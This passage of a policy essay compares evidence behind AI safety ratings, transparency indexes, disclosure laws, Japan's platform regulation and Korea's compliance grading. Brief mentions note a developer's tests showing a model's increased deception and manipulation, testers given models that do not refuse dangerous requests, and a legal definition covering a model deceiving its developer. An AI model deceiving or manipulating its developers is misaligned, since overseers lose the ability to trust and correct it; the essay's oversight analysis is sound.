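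So the second explanation probably accounts for more of the gap. But "careful" may be too generous a word for the companies that answered. Most are also large, with staff who can fill in a long questionnaire, and they publish more to begin with.

The institute could separate the two explanations fairly easily. It already marks the survey answers in its sheets, so reviewers could grade each company with and without them, and the difference would show the effect of answering. Companies that start or stop answering could also provide evidence. In 2026, for the first time since the first edition, xAI did not submit answers, and its grade fell. But the reviewers were also reacting to the sexual images of minors made with Grok, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing answers alone.

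### A study that scored silence as zero

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of these commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers' search found no sufficient document.

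The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues defend their rule as the fairer one, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. That makes it fair between companies, but buyers will find the result hard to use. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. Some of the sixteen companies also hardly develop models whose weights would need protecting. The 17% is the share of indicators for which the researchers found proof, so the companies may protect their weights much better than that figure suggests, or no better.

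Suppose half of all companies protect their model weights well, and 30% of those publish an account of their security, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 100 companies, 35 that protect their weights well and 45 that don't would publish nothing. A company's silence should then lower a buyer's estimate that it protects its weights well from 50% to about 44%, a much smaller drop than a score of zero seems to imply.

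Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, later asked companies about the same subject and found that 8 of 13 disclosed measures against the theft of their models. The two studies cover partly different companies, but Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that companies made for their index, so some of the earlier zeros may have meant only that nobody had asked. The new answers are still self-reports, and a company earns the point for describing its security, whether or not that security is good.

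### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, shows how much a score can depend on who gathers the evidence. A company earns one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main model, from the size of the training data to the policy for deleting users' data. The index's method of gathering evidence changed in each edition.

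| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40 |

In 2024 the researchers asked each company for a report covering every indicator. In these reports, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information earned three of them about half their points. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 therefore came from the researchers' requests for information. The companies did become more open, which is what the index is meant to measure, but they did not necessarily run their models more safely.

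The fall to 40 in 2025 has several causes. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and made some criteria stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for any clear description of a model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and fewer agreed to write reports.

Comparing only the nine companies in both editions removes one of these causes. Seven of them still scored lower, including Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, Meta, from 60 to 31, and OpenAI, from 49 to 35. The other two rose, IBM from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72.

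Some of the declines were real. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral's case is less clear. In 2024 it wrote its own report, about a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers compiled the report, about a closed model.

Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. To see why, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators on which a company can score only by publishing something, such as terms of use or a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, against 3.5 for the others. They were already more open, but by a smaller margin than the overall scores suggest, so writing the report probably raised their scores too. The groups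 are small, with seven companies in one and six in the other, but the result suggests that both explanations of the AI Safety Index's survey pattern are partly true.

Scores also rose after the first marking. The researchers sent each company its provisional result, and the companies then corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 indicators. This raised the average score by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The researchers had also supplied examples of good answers, and almost all of IBM's answers follow their format. Supplying examples is a sensible way to get comparable answers, but it means that IBM's score of 95 partly reflects effort and good instructions. The score is no reason to think that IBM's models are twice as safe as Anthropic's, which scored 46.

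Whether a company answers also depends on who is asking. Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 but had not written a report for the 2025 transparency index, although it discussed its scores with the index's researchers at length. Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu AI, did not reply to those researchers. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score. xAI and Midjourney also wrote no report, but the researchers scored them anyway, and they share last place with 14. A buyer who looks only at the table of results would think worse of these two than of the three companies that declined.

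### Missing and thin system cards

When a company publishes no system card for a model, as with xAI's Grok 4, a rater has little evidence about that model. According to Wan and colleagues, Meta published a model card for its Llama 4 models but no technical report. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 had described which kinds of harmful request the company considered.

Documents can also leave out the information a buyer most needs. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for dangerous abilities for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai's report on GLM-5 gives the model's score on a test of finding flaws in real software, but presents it as evidence of skill and does not treat that skill as a risk. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 includes risk tests but does not assign the model a risk level. The tests showed an increase in deception and manipulation, and readers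 have to decide for themselves whether that is acceptable.

Smaller open models often have even less documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, but only 75.2% had any safety-specific content. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content and didn't describe any testing. Popular models were no better documented than others, so a hospital that downloads one can't assume that other users have already checked its documentation.

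Companies are more willing to publish results that make them look good. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of 13 companies disclosed evaluations of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results help sell a model, while reports of risks could help someone sue the company.

### The terms on which outsiders test models

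The table above counts outside tests done before a model's release as company evidence, because the public usually learns about them from the company. These are the terms that applied to the flagship models in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Company | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Who decides what the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five organisations, including the British and American government institutes | Two to three weeks | OpenAI has the final say on its system card, and testers need its approval to publish results from before the release |
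| Google DeepMind | Three firms | Two to three weeks | Google writes a summary and has the final say |
| Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review and possible cuts, and Anthropic writes its own summary |
| Meta | Eight firms | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai | None | None | No tests to report |

The institute found no details for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

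Some terms are less restrictive. OpenAI gave testers versions of its model that do not refuse dangerous requests, and Google switched off its safety filters for them. This matters because a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI also lets testers publish without approval after a model's release, provided they test the released version. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so the company is not always the one withholding results.

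Two or three weeks is a short time to look for abilities that a model does not readily show. Both companies also limited how many requests testers could make, though the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers. Meta's outside tests ended before its own staff were using the model widely, while OpenAI's ended afterward. This timing makes little difference to a hospital, but it matters to anyone worried about what a model could do inside the company that built it.

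The most serious restriction on testers is the company's right to the final say over what is published. If a tester finds ten problems and the company's summary mentions only the six it has fixed, the summary may be accurate and still leave out four. OpenAI says it shows testers its summaries in advance so they can confirm the facts, which protects against errors better than against omissions. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a report that the tester published under its own name.

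Programmes that pay people to find ways around a model's safeguards have similar limits. Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects notice. xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but excludes the model's behaviour.

An independent review would go further than any of these arrangements. In such a review, an outside expert checks whether the company ran its own tests properly and read the results correctly. The index has an indicator for this, and the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". (Some testers are also paid by the companies, which raises a separate question about their independence.)

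### Reasons for withholding evidence

Companies withhold evidence mainly to protect security and trade secrets, and both reasons are sometimes good. Wang and colleagues add that a company may not be free to publish what it has shared with governments or other companies.

Companies' explanations for withholding information vary in quality. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google more often gave a specific reason. For example, it argued that disclosing a model's computing power along with details of its design could help a competitor or an attacker work out how Google had built it. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 indicators.

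You can test a company's reason for withholding information by checking whether a similar company has published it. The security argument against describing protections for model weights looks weak, because Anthropic and Google both disclose enough to earn that point, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The test is less useful for training costs and computing power. IBM disclosed both, but for a small model that cost about $10 million. Companies building the most advanced models have more to lose from disclosure, and the developers whose models probably took the most computing power disclose the least about it.

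A company that has a reason not to publish a document can usually still show it to a customer in confidence. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give them more reason to be open. If a developer has published only a summary of outside tests, a hospital could ask for the full report or for permission to speak to the testers, and offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

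## Check what the law makes firms disclose and who verifies it

A government can require every AI developer to hand over its test reports, while a buyer such as a hospital can only ask for them. Legal requirements therefore give raters more consistent information across companies. How much buyers can trust that information depends on whether anyone checks it, and AI disclosure laws are so new that it is too early to tell. Japan has required similar reports from online platforms since 2021, and its government has published enough about them for an outsider to trace a company's claim from its report to the official conclusion.

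### How Japan's platform law works

The Japanese law protects businesses that sell or advertise through large online platforms. Many of these businesses have little choice but to use them. Shibata and Wakui (2023), in *Agile Platform Regulation*, report that 77% of sellers on one of the two largest online malls and 64% on the other considered that mall essential to their business.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the scheme as co-regulation. The law sets general duties, companies decide how to meet them and report on it, and a public body reviews the reports. METI's *Evaluation of Transparency and Fairness for Specified Digital Platforms Compiled* (2025) presents this as a way of balancing innovation and regulation. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2020), and METI's own accounts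 give these steps:

1. Designation. The government sets size thresholds for each line of business, and METI designates the companies above them. It began with the online malls of Amazon, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan (now LY Corporation) and the app stores of Apple and Google. It later added advertising platforms, including Meta's and TikTok's.
2. Disclosure of terms. A company must tell sellers what mainly decides their place in search results, whether payment affects it, what data the company collects and how to complain. It must also give reasons when it suspends a seller.
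3. A yearly report. The company describes its disclosures, its procedures and its handling of complaints, and assesses itself on all three.
4. Evidence from business users. Sellers can report a company to the minister, and the company may not retaliate. METI also surveys sellers and has trade associations run consultation desks for them.
5. An expert panel. In the first round, ten experts sent each company about 100 questions. In 2025 the review concentrated on about three themes per company, with two rounds of written questions and, as a rule, no hearings.
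6. A published evaluation. The minister publishes it with an outline of the company's report, and the company must try to improve.
7. Recommendations and orders. METI can publicly recommend changes. If a company ignores a recommendation about disclosure, METI can order it to comply, and breaching the order carries a fine of up to ¥1 million, or about €7,000 at the 2023 exchange rate.
8. Referral. If a company seems to be breaking competition law, METI can ask the Japan Fair Trade Commission to act. It must do so if the conduct affected several sellers or did substantial harm.

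### One finding from start to finish

The law requires LY Corporation, which runs the online mall Yahoo! Shopping, to report how many complaints it receives. In its 2025 report, the company counted eight among 336,233 inquiries from sellers. It attributed the low number to clearer guidelines, stricter policing of dishonest sellers and the absence of major system failures. It also reported that 90% of respondents to its help desk survey were satisfied.

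The figure depended on what LY counted as a complaint. METI's full evaluation of the online malls, *2025年度 デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関する評価（オンラインモール分野）* (2025), reproduces the definition. LY counted a complaint only if its action had caused the seller a loss or disadvantage and the seller questioned whether LY had applied its own rules properly. It filed everything else as an inquiry or an opinion. It counted a dispute only if a seller had gone to court or applied for mediation, and it reported none.

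METI then asked how many sellers had appealed against LY's decisions. In fiscal 2023 they had appealed against 26 product removals, 25 store suspensions and 124 store closures, 175 decisions in all. The eight complaints were from fiscal 2024 and were slightly more than the year before, so LY must have counted fewer than eight complaints in fiscal 2023, when it received the 175 appeals.

Evidence from sellers supported this. METI's consultation desk logged 166 consultations about LY in fiscal 2024. In METI's survey, almost 10% of the Yahoo! Shopping sellers who responded said they had appealed against the removal or suspension of a listing without getting a satisfactory explanation. When METI asked whether LY could count the objections that fell outside its definition, LY answered that this would be difficult because it did not sort them by type, and that it saw limited value in a precise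 count of every opinion.

METI concluded that an appeal against a suspension is plainly a complaint. It also judged that many of the sellers who contacted its desk had already failed to get a solution from LY, so the true number of complaints had to be higher than eight. It credited LY for recording other opinions in the same system and for planning an appeals form, and asked the company to reconsider its definition of a complaint. LY said it was already doing so.

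Sellers can be wrong too, and METI cautions that their accounts may not match a platform's terms and may lack detail. But even if only one in ten of the 166 consultations were a justified complaint, there would be about 17, twice LY's total. Most dissatisfied sellers also probably never contact a ministry.

LY had stated its definition, so its figure wasn't false, but it would have misled anyone who used it to compare platforms. METI's summary of the evaluations, *2025年度 特定デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関する経済産業大臣による評価 概要* (2025), reports that Rakuten's complaints rose from 10 to 144 in a year after it began to include calls to other desks, and Apple's rose from 4 to 342 when it added appeals over removed apps. Ranking the two malls by complaints would have put Yahoo! Shopping far ahead of Rakuten, largely because Rakuten had broadened its count.

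### What sellers could and could not tell the ministry

Sellers gave the most useful evidence of how a company's procedures work in practice. Amazon told METI that it had moved its domestic manager, who deals with Japanese sellers and authorities, into its legal department, and that disagreements could now go to senior managers. METI accepted that the system existed. But 40% of the sellers who had contacted Amazon with a complaint or question found the response inadequate, and some told the consultation desk about template answers and being passed between departments. METI asked Amazon to improve how the system runs.

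Of the app developers whose accounts or apps Google had suspended, removed or otherwise refused, 20% said that Google had reversed the decision on appeal although they had changed nothing. Google's own account lacked this information. In its advertising business, Google had reversed 85% of the decisions that website owners appealed, but did not count how many of the reversed decisions had been mistakes. The 85% is not an error rate, because some owners may have fixed a real problem before they appealed. METI noticed that the number of mistakes was missing and asked Google to work it out.

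Sellers could help much less in checking how Rakuten ranks products in its search results. Rakuten said that a yearly internal audit had found no favouritism towards its own businesses, and that buying its delivery service does not in itself raise a shop's position. In METI's survey, 17% of sellers said that shops need paid services to get a good position. Sellers can see where their products appear but not how the algorithm put them there, so the survey shows distrust but doesn't establish favouritism. METI asked Rakuten to support its account with evidence, such as data on where advertisements appear.

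Shibata and Wakui mention a panel member's view that a platform's explanations of its data and algorithms are not enough, however detailed. They propose that independent auditors check the data and algorithms, and that experts hired by METI, Japan's economy ministry, check the auditors. They doubt that companies would accept this without a stronger law.

AI buyers are in the same position, since they cannot observe a developer's safety testing. A consultation desk for AI customers would therefore be good at detecting poor service but weak at detecting poor safety testing, because that requires staff, auditors or inspectors with access to the company.

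METI published drafts of its next evaluations on November 20, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 20. *Meta広告のアカウント停止相談、4月に221件 経産省が巨大IT6社の評価案* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, reports 221 consultations about suspended Meta advertising accounts in April.

### What Japan has enforced

METI's *規制の事後評価書* (2026), the ministry's own review of the law, lists formal recommendations to two companies and the formal referral of one. A unit of seven staff, not counting managers and part-timers, administers the law.

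METI sent the recommendations to Amazon and Apple on August 2, 2024, three and a half years after the law took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published METI recommendations to Amazon, Apple and iTunes*, Amazon had not clearly told sellers that it decides each product's fee category, and had changed some categories without notice. Apple had repeatedly published its terms without a Japanese translation. Amazon had to report on its compliance every three months for a year. METI could establish both failures by comparing documents with the law, without judging how well either company treated anyone.

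The referral, also about Amazon, concerned pressure on sellers to lower their prices. METI's *法施行３年後見直しの考え方*, a note on the review of the law, dates the referral to November 25, 2024. The next day, the Fair Trade Commission raided Amazon Japan's headquarters on suspicion that the company made low prices a condition for a prominent place on product pages (The Japan Times, 2024). On November 11, 2026, the commission approved Amazon's plan to change its practices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Such an approval ends a case without a finding that the company broke the law.

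The commission suspected that the system had operated since September 2019, more than three years before METI published its first evaluation. The process eventually brought the matter to an authority that could search offices, but anyone who had relied on the early evaluations would have learned about the suspicion late.

A different Japanese law, on harmful online content, produced a faster result. Mahmud (2026) reports in *Japan tells X, Google to improve transparency on tackling harmful online content* that the communications ministry found the transparency reports of X, Google, Meta and two other companies incomplete in July 2026. An ordinance lists what those reports must contain, so officials could check them against the list. Such a check shows whether a company answered every question, but not whether its answers were true.

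### The same steps for AI developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers must meet these duties whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Hiroshima reporting framework grew out of a G7 initiative under Japan's presidency in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run it since February 2025.

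| Regime | Who reports | What is public | What only the authority sees | Who checks | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's platform law | Designated platforms | Outline of the yearly report, and METI's evaluation | Confidential answers and figures | METI, with evidence from sellers and an expert panel | Fine of up to ¥500,000 for a false report |
| EU code of practice (safety chapter) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in many cases | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
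| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for models used in-house | No routine check, but the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
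| Hiroshima framework | Any developer that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire in seven parts | Nothing, because it has no regulator | Nobody verifies the answers | None |

The EU comes closest to Japan's method and has much stronger powers. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. But the public sees less than in California, because the main reports go to the AI Office and companies publish only summaries, and only when these serve a safety purpose.

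California relies on publication and on people inside the companies. Large developers must publish their frameworks and follow them, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. But nobody checks routinely whether a published model report is accurate, and developers may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security. (Illinois goes further, with compulsory independent audits from 2028.)

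LY's case suggests that the California penalty will miss some misleading figures. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that counts only some of its failed tests as failures, and explains how it counts them, would probably not have broken the law. But a rater that repeats the count without that explanation would still mislead its readers.

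Incident reports are better protected against this, because the California law itself defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from catastrophic risks, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk. The developer still judges whether an event qualifies. The state will publish only an anonymised summary of the reports, starting in 2027, so a hospital will be able to learn about incidents across the industry but not whether its own supplier had one.

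Regulators have had little time to enforce the AI rules. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. New York cannot yet enforce its law, and the Hiroshima framework is voluntary. METI took 42 months to issue its first recommendations, so a lack of penalties in California or Europe would not yet show that companies are complying.

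#### Does any of these authorities grade developers?

None of the four AI regimes provides for a public grade or ranking of developers. The AI Office publishes the names of the companies that signed the code, and the OECD publishes the answers of those that completed its questionnaire, so both show which companies took part.

METI does not give scores or ranks either, although some competition authorities grade companies' compliance programmes. Its evaluations list what each company did well, what went wrong and what it should do next. METI "asks" for something that the law or its guidelines specifically require, "expects" voluntary improvements that go beyond them, and "watches" matters it plans to check later. The summary also marks each request as new or continuing, which is the closest thing to a grade. Four of the five requests to Meta in 2025 were continuing ones, including one to examine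 whether it verifies the identity of enough advertisers. A buyer could learn more from such a list than from a grade such as C+, but would have to read each company's list separately.

Outsiders who compare developers with the legal standards give their own view. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the third draft of the EU code. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. They state that the comparison does not indicate legal compliance, so a buyer should be wary of any rating that presents such a comparison as evidence of compliance.

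### How much to leave to the companies

METI argues for leaving companies discretion because they know their own business and can adapt faster than a ministry can write rules. Some results support this. In 2022, about 70–80% of surveyed businesses found that the platforms' information and support had become clearer and more courteous, according to METI's *Evaluation on Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2022). Google, for instance, worked out a certification and monitoring system with Japanese developers of online crane games, whose apps would have been affected by a change to its gambling policy. A detailed statute would probably not have covered this case.

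Shibata and Wakui had expected the law to fail because they thought platforms had no reason to cooperate, the fines were too small and METI had too few people. By early 2023 they had changed their minds, and they reported that most competition scholars who followed the law agreed. They suggest that companies cooperated because they wanted to look like good trading partners, feared bad publicity in METI's evaluation and hoped to avoid a harsher law like the EU's Digital Markets Act. But they admit that global companies may have been changing their practices anyway. The surveys cannot show whether the law caused the changes, since METI had no comparable group of platforms outside the law.

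Another argument for discretion in AI is that Anthropic has already had to rewrite the risk thresholds in its own policy, and thresholds set by law in 2023 would probably have been harder to change.

Discretion has achieved less where cooperation costs a company a lot of money. Shibata and Wakui observed that neither Apple nor Google had substantially changed its rules on payments inside apps, and that no platform had introduced compensation for sellers it wrongly suspended. According to METI's *Digital Platforms*, Japan later moved app stores out of the scheme and into a separate smartphone competition law, which took full effect on December 18, 2025. One member of METI's panel said in 2025 that critical problems had almost disappeared, while another thought the process had not fully uncovered how platforms use data and favour their own services. Both may be right, because the remaining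 problems are the ones outsiders can't observe.

Broad duties can be a burden to companies too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues in *Japan's Self-Reporting Rules* that standards such as fairness leave companies guessing what METI wants. It estimates the cost at ¥150–200 million a year per platform. In its 2026 review, METI judged that the burden was not excessive but said nobody could put a figure on it, so the review doesn't refute ITIF's estimate. ITIF's claim that the law leaves Japanese platforms untouched is weaker, since METI criticised Rakuten and LY, which are both Japanese.

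The Japanese record supports letting companies choose their methods but not their definitions. LY could reasonably decide how to answer its sellers. Letting it decide what counted as a complaint made its figure useless for comparison, and METI needed a survey, a consultation desk and two rounds of questions to show this. The same division would suit AI. Developers could choose how to test for dangerous abilities, while the law defined what counts as a failed test, an incident or an outside evaluation. California's law defines incidents but lets developers write the frameworks that they must then follow. Until the law defines more of these terms, buyers who see a number from a developer's report in a rating should look up how the developer defined it.

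## Learn from ratings that competition authorities already run

The competition authorities of South Korea and Italy grade companies on their compliance with the law, whereas Japan's economy ministry reviews large platforms without grading them. The Korean and Italian schemes have both run long enough to leave a record that outsiders can study. Companies apply voluntarily, and a good grade earns them rewards. The two schemes differ mainly in their evidence. Korea grades the arrangements a company has made to prevent violations, relying largely on the company's own description of them. Italy starts with what courts, police and other public bodies already know about the company and its managers.

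### How Korea grades compliance programmes

A compliance programme is the set of rules, training and internal checks a company uses to try to stop its staff from breaking the law. Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), has promoted these programmes since 2001 and graded them since 2006. Korea describes the scheme in a note for the OECD's *Competition Compliance Programmes* (2021). To count as having a programme, a company must meet eight requirements, which the KFTC keeps general so that companies can design programmes that suit them.

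A company can ask for a grade after it has run its programme for a year. It submits a report on the programme that can run to 200 or 300 pages, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2024). The Korea Fair Trade Mediation Agency, a public body, then takes about six months to evaluate the company, and its staff conduct interviews and visit the premises. They look at seven areas:

- formal adoption of the programme, including a statement by the chief executive
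- support from management, such as a compliance manager with money and staff
- the compliance manual
- training
- monitoring, including risk assessment and a channel for whistleblowers
- penalties and rewards for employees
- regular evaluation and updating of the programme

A company could do well in all seven while its sales managers fix prices with a competitor. The KFTC therefore lowers the grade or deducts points separately for known violations.

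Companies can also collect bonus points, some of which have little to do with obeying the law. Kim & Chang, another Korean law firm, describes the 2024 rules in an article on the legal directory Legal 500. A company could get 0.2 points for taking part in an event about the programmes and answering a survey, and 0.4 for presenting a case study. It could also get 0.7 points for each business partner it helped to earn at least a B, up to four points in all. Asia Business Daily's *POSCO Group Supports SMEs in Implementing 'Fair Trade Compliance Program,' Achieving Results* reports that four suppliers coached by the steel group POSCO all got an AA, the second-highest grade, at their first attempt. Under the 2024 rules, four such suppliers would earn the company that coached them 2.8 points. The suppliers may well have better programmes now, but their success also suggests how much it helps to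 prepare with someone who knows what the evaluators want.

### How the rewards changed, and who applied

From 2002 the KFTC cut the fines of companies that had a programme and excused them from publicising their violations. Korea admits in its note that some companies then set up token programmes just to collect the rewards. The KFTC introduced the grades in 2006 so that rewards would depend on how well a programme ran. In 2010 it transferred the grading from a private federation to the public agency to make it fairer and more credible.

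In July 2013 it stopped accepting applications from companies that had broken competition law in the previous two years. By 2017 it had also abolished the reductions in fines, which critics said had no basis in law, and had started to charge most applicants for the evaluation. In 2019 it let past violators apply again, but counted their violations in the grade.

The fine reductions came back in 2024, this time with a legal basis. A company rated AA can get up to 10% off a fine, and one rated AAA up to 15%. Either can get another 5% if its programme caught the violation and the company stopped it before the KFTC began to investigate, so the maximum is 20%. A company can use the reduction once during the two years its grade is valid. There is no reduction for price fixing or bid rigging, for violations that began before the programme, or for violations in which senior officers or compliance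 staff took part.

Companies had anticipated the change. Hyundai E&C's *2023 CP 운영기준 편람* (2023), a large builder's compliance manual, lists the fine reduction the company expected for each grade, from 10% for an A to 20% for a AAA. The evaluation costs a first-time applicant 6.6 million won, or less than $5,000, and small businesses pay nothing.

Applications have risen sharply since. The KFTC assessed 78 companies in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Securities Earns 'AA' Rating in Fair Trade Commission CP Assessment* (2025), compared with seven applicants in 2020. The government also promoted the programmes during these years, so the money may not explain the whole increase. But the early token programmes and the recent increase both suggest that many companies apply for the rewards.

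### What self-selection does to the share of good grades

Korea's note gives the number of applicants and grades for every year from 2006 to 2020. The table shows the share of applicants who got an A, AA or AAA in some of those years.

| Year | Applicants | Graded A or better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 2009 | 54 | 27 | 50% |
| 2012 | 39 | 27 | 69% |
| 2013 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
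| 2016 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| 2018 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| 2020 | 7 | 3 | 43% |

Between 2006 and 2018, the number of Korean companies with a good grade fell from 23 to 10. Their share of applicants, shown in the last column, rose because the number of other applicants fell even faster, from 37 to one. The last column alone would therefore give the misleading impression that Korean companies had become much better at compliance.

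Most of the explanation is probably that companies expecting a poor grade have little reason to apply. The 2013 ban on recent violators also removed some weak candidates. The companies that stayed may have improved, or the evaluators may have become more lenient, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The 43% in 2020 fits the same pattern, since the KFTC had just readmitted past violators, but with seven applicants, one company changes the share by 14 points.

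Suppose 100 companies have a programme, and 50 of them would get an A or better if the KFTC graded them all. Ten of these 50 apply for a grade, and only one of the other 50 does. The KFTC then grades 11 companies and gives ten of them an A or better, as in 2018, although half of all the programmes would get less than an A.

An individual grade is still useful to customers when companies choose whether to apply, because the ten companies in the example do have good programmes. But self-selection makes a missing grade hard to interpret. Of the 89 companies that did not apply, 40 have good programmes, so a customer should lower its estimate of an ungraded company's chance of having one only slightly, from 50% to 45%. In Grossman's market, buyers assume the worst of a seller that discloses nothing, so those 40 companies would have applied. In Korea, about 730 major companies had a programme at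 the end of 2022, so ungraded companies are much too common for anyone to think badly of them.

The problem disappears when companies have no choice about taking part, as with the banks in Britain's compulsory rankings or the platforms that Japan's government designates. It is smaller in ratings that cover companies whether or not they apply, such as the AI Safety Index, although those companies can still choose whether to answer the survey. A voluntary safety certificate for AI developers would have the full problem seen in Korea.

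### When a graded company breaks the law

A buyer would most like to know how often companies with good grades later break the law. Korea's note counts grades for 15 years but not later sanctions. The KFTC clearly expected some, because its rules lowered a company's grade by one level if the KFTC referred it to prosecutors and by two if the KFTC fined it.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret. One reward for a AAA grade is a two-year exemption from investigations that the KFTC opens on its own initiative, and an AA grade brings a year and a half. Companies with good grades could therefore have cleaner records than others even if they behaved no better, because the KFTC would investigate them less often.

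In April 2025 the KFTC replaced the automatic downgrade with a five-point deduction, which doesn't apply to first-time applicants. The law firm Lee & Ko explains the new rules in another article on Legal 500. A AAA requires 90 points out of 100 and an AA 80. Under the old rule, a company with 96 points and a fine would have fallen from AAA to A. It now drops to 91 points and keeps its AAA. A company with 84 points drops to 79 and gets an A, which no longer earns any rewards from the 2026 evaluation onwards. Whether a fined company loses its rewards therefore depends on how far its score was above the threshold. The deduction equals the five points a company could earn under the 2024 rules by helping its partners and applying every year.

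The KFTC made other parts of the scheme stricter. It abolished the three lowest grades and the rewards for an A. Its evaluators now mainly visit companies with at least 80 points after the first two stages, so the companies in line for rewards get the closest checks. An evaluation committee can also lower or withhold a grade if a company's violations cause public controversy or damage the scheme's credibility.

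The first draft would also have raised the minimum score for an AA from 80 to 85 points and for an A from 70 to 80. Asia Business Daily's *Hankyung Association Expresses Concern Over Confusion Among Companies* reports that the Korea Economic Association, which represents businesses, objected that the KFTC had announced the change ten days before the application deadline, although companies plan for a particular score at the start of the year. The association also called the committee's new power too vague. The final rules kept the old minimum scores but still gave the committee its new power.

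The argument for treating violators more gently is that they need compliance programmes most. Lee & Ko says that under the old rules, companies with a violation on their record had virtually no chance of a high grade and gave up on their programmes. If so, the change may well prevent some violations. But it also makes the grade less informative for buyers choosing a supplier. A company's record of violations is the main evidence the KFTC has without asking the company, and it now counts for at most five points unless the committee steps in.

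The KFTC also no longer suspends a company's evaluation while investigating it, according to MLex's *Revised competition compliance program takes effect in South Korea* (2025). The suspension was unfair to companies that turned out to have done nothing wrong. But a customer who sees a new AA rating now has to check separately whether the company is under investigation.

In February 2026 the KFTC fined three sugar producers a combined 408.3 billion won, or about $283 million, for coordinating the prices they charged other businesses over several years (Lee, 2026, *KFTC fines 'Big Three' sugar cartel, seeks stronger enforcement tools*). One of them, Samyang, responded that it had introduced a compliance programme, according to Digital Today. If Samyang has never applied for a grade, it could apply under the rules after a year and lose no points for the cartel, unless the committee intervened.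 Even if the programme were excellent by then, a customer who relied on the grade alone would not learn that Samyang had recently overcharged businesses like its own.

### How Italy's legality rating works

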